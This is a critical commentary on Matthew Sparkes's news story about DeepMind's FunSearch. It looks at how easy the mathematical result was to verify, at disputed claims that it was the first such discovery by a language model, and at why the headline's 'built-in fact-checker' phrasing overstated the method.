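Sparkes's opening line attributes the claim to DeepMind with the word "claims". The evidence was unusually good because anyone could check it without relying on DeepMind. Any two points have exactly one third point in line with them, so a checker only has to confirm that this third point is missing for each of the 130,816 pairs. A home computer can do that almost instantly.

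It is unclear whom Sparkes asked for outside comment. The result was easy to check, so an independent mathematician was needed mainly to judge how much it mattered. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told Scientific American that nobody had previously shown a system based on a language model going beyond what mathematicians and computer scientists knew. In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's own announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) also called the discoveries a first.

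That part of the claim is more open to dispute. In 2025 Mario Krenn, who leads a laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, called DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve "the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose LLMs" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. The two views may be compatible, since FunSearch's version of PaLM 2 specialised in writing code.

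The weakest part of what is known of Sparkes's story is the phrase "built-in fact-checker" in the headline. FunSearch's evaluator could run a program and score the result, but it could not have checked a date or a medical claim. The method worked only on problems whose answers a computer could score, but a reader might easily have concluded that DeepMind had found a general way to stop chatbots making things up. In his opening line, Sparkes wrote that the system solved mathematical problems "while filtering out mistakes", which is closer to what it did.

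The central claim has held up well. In 2023 it was news that a language model could contribute anything new to mathematics, and by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems.
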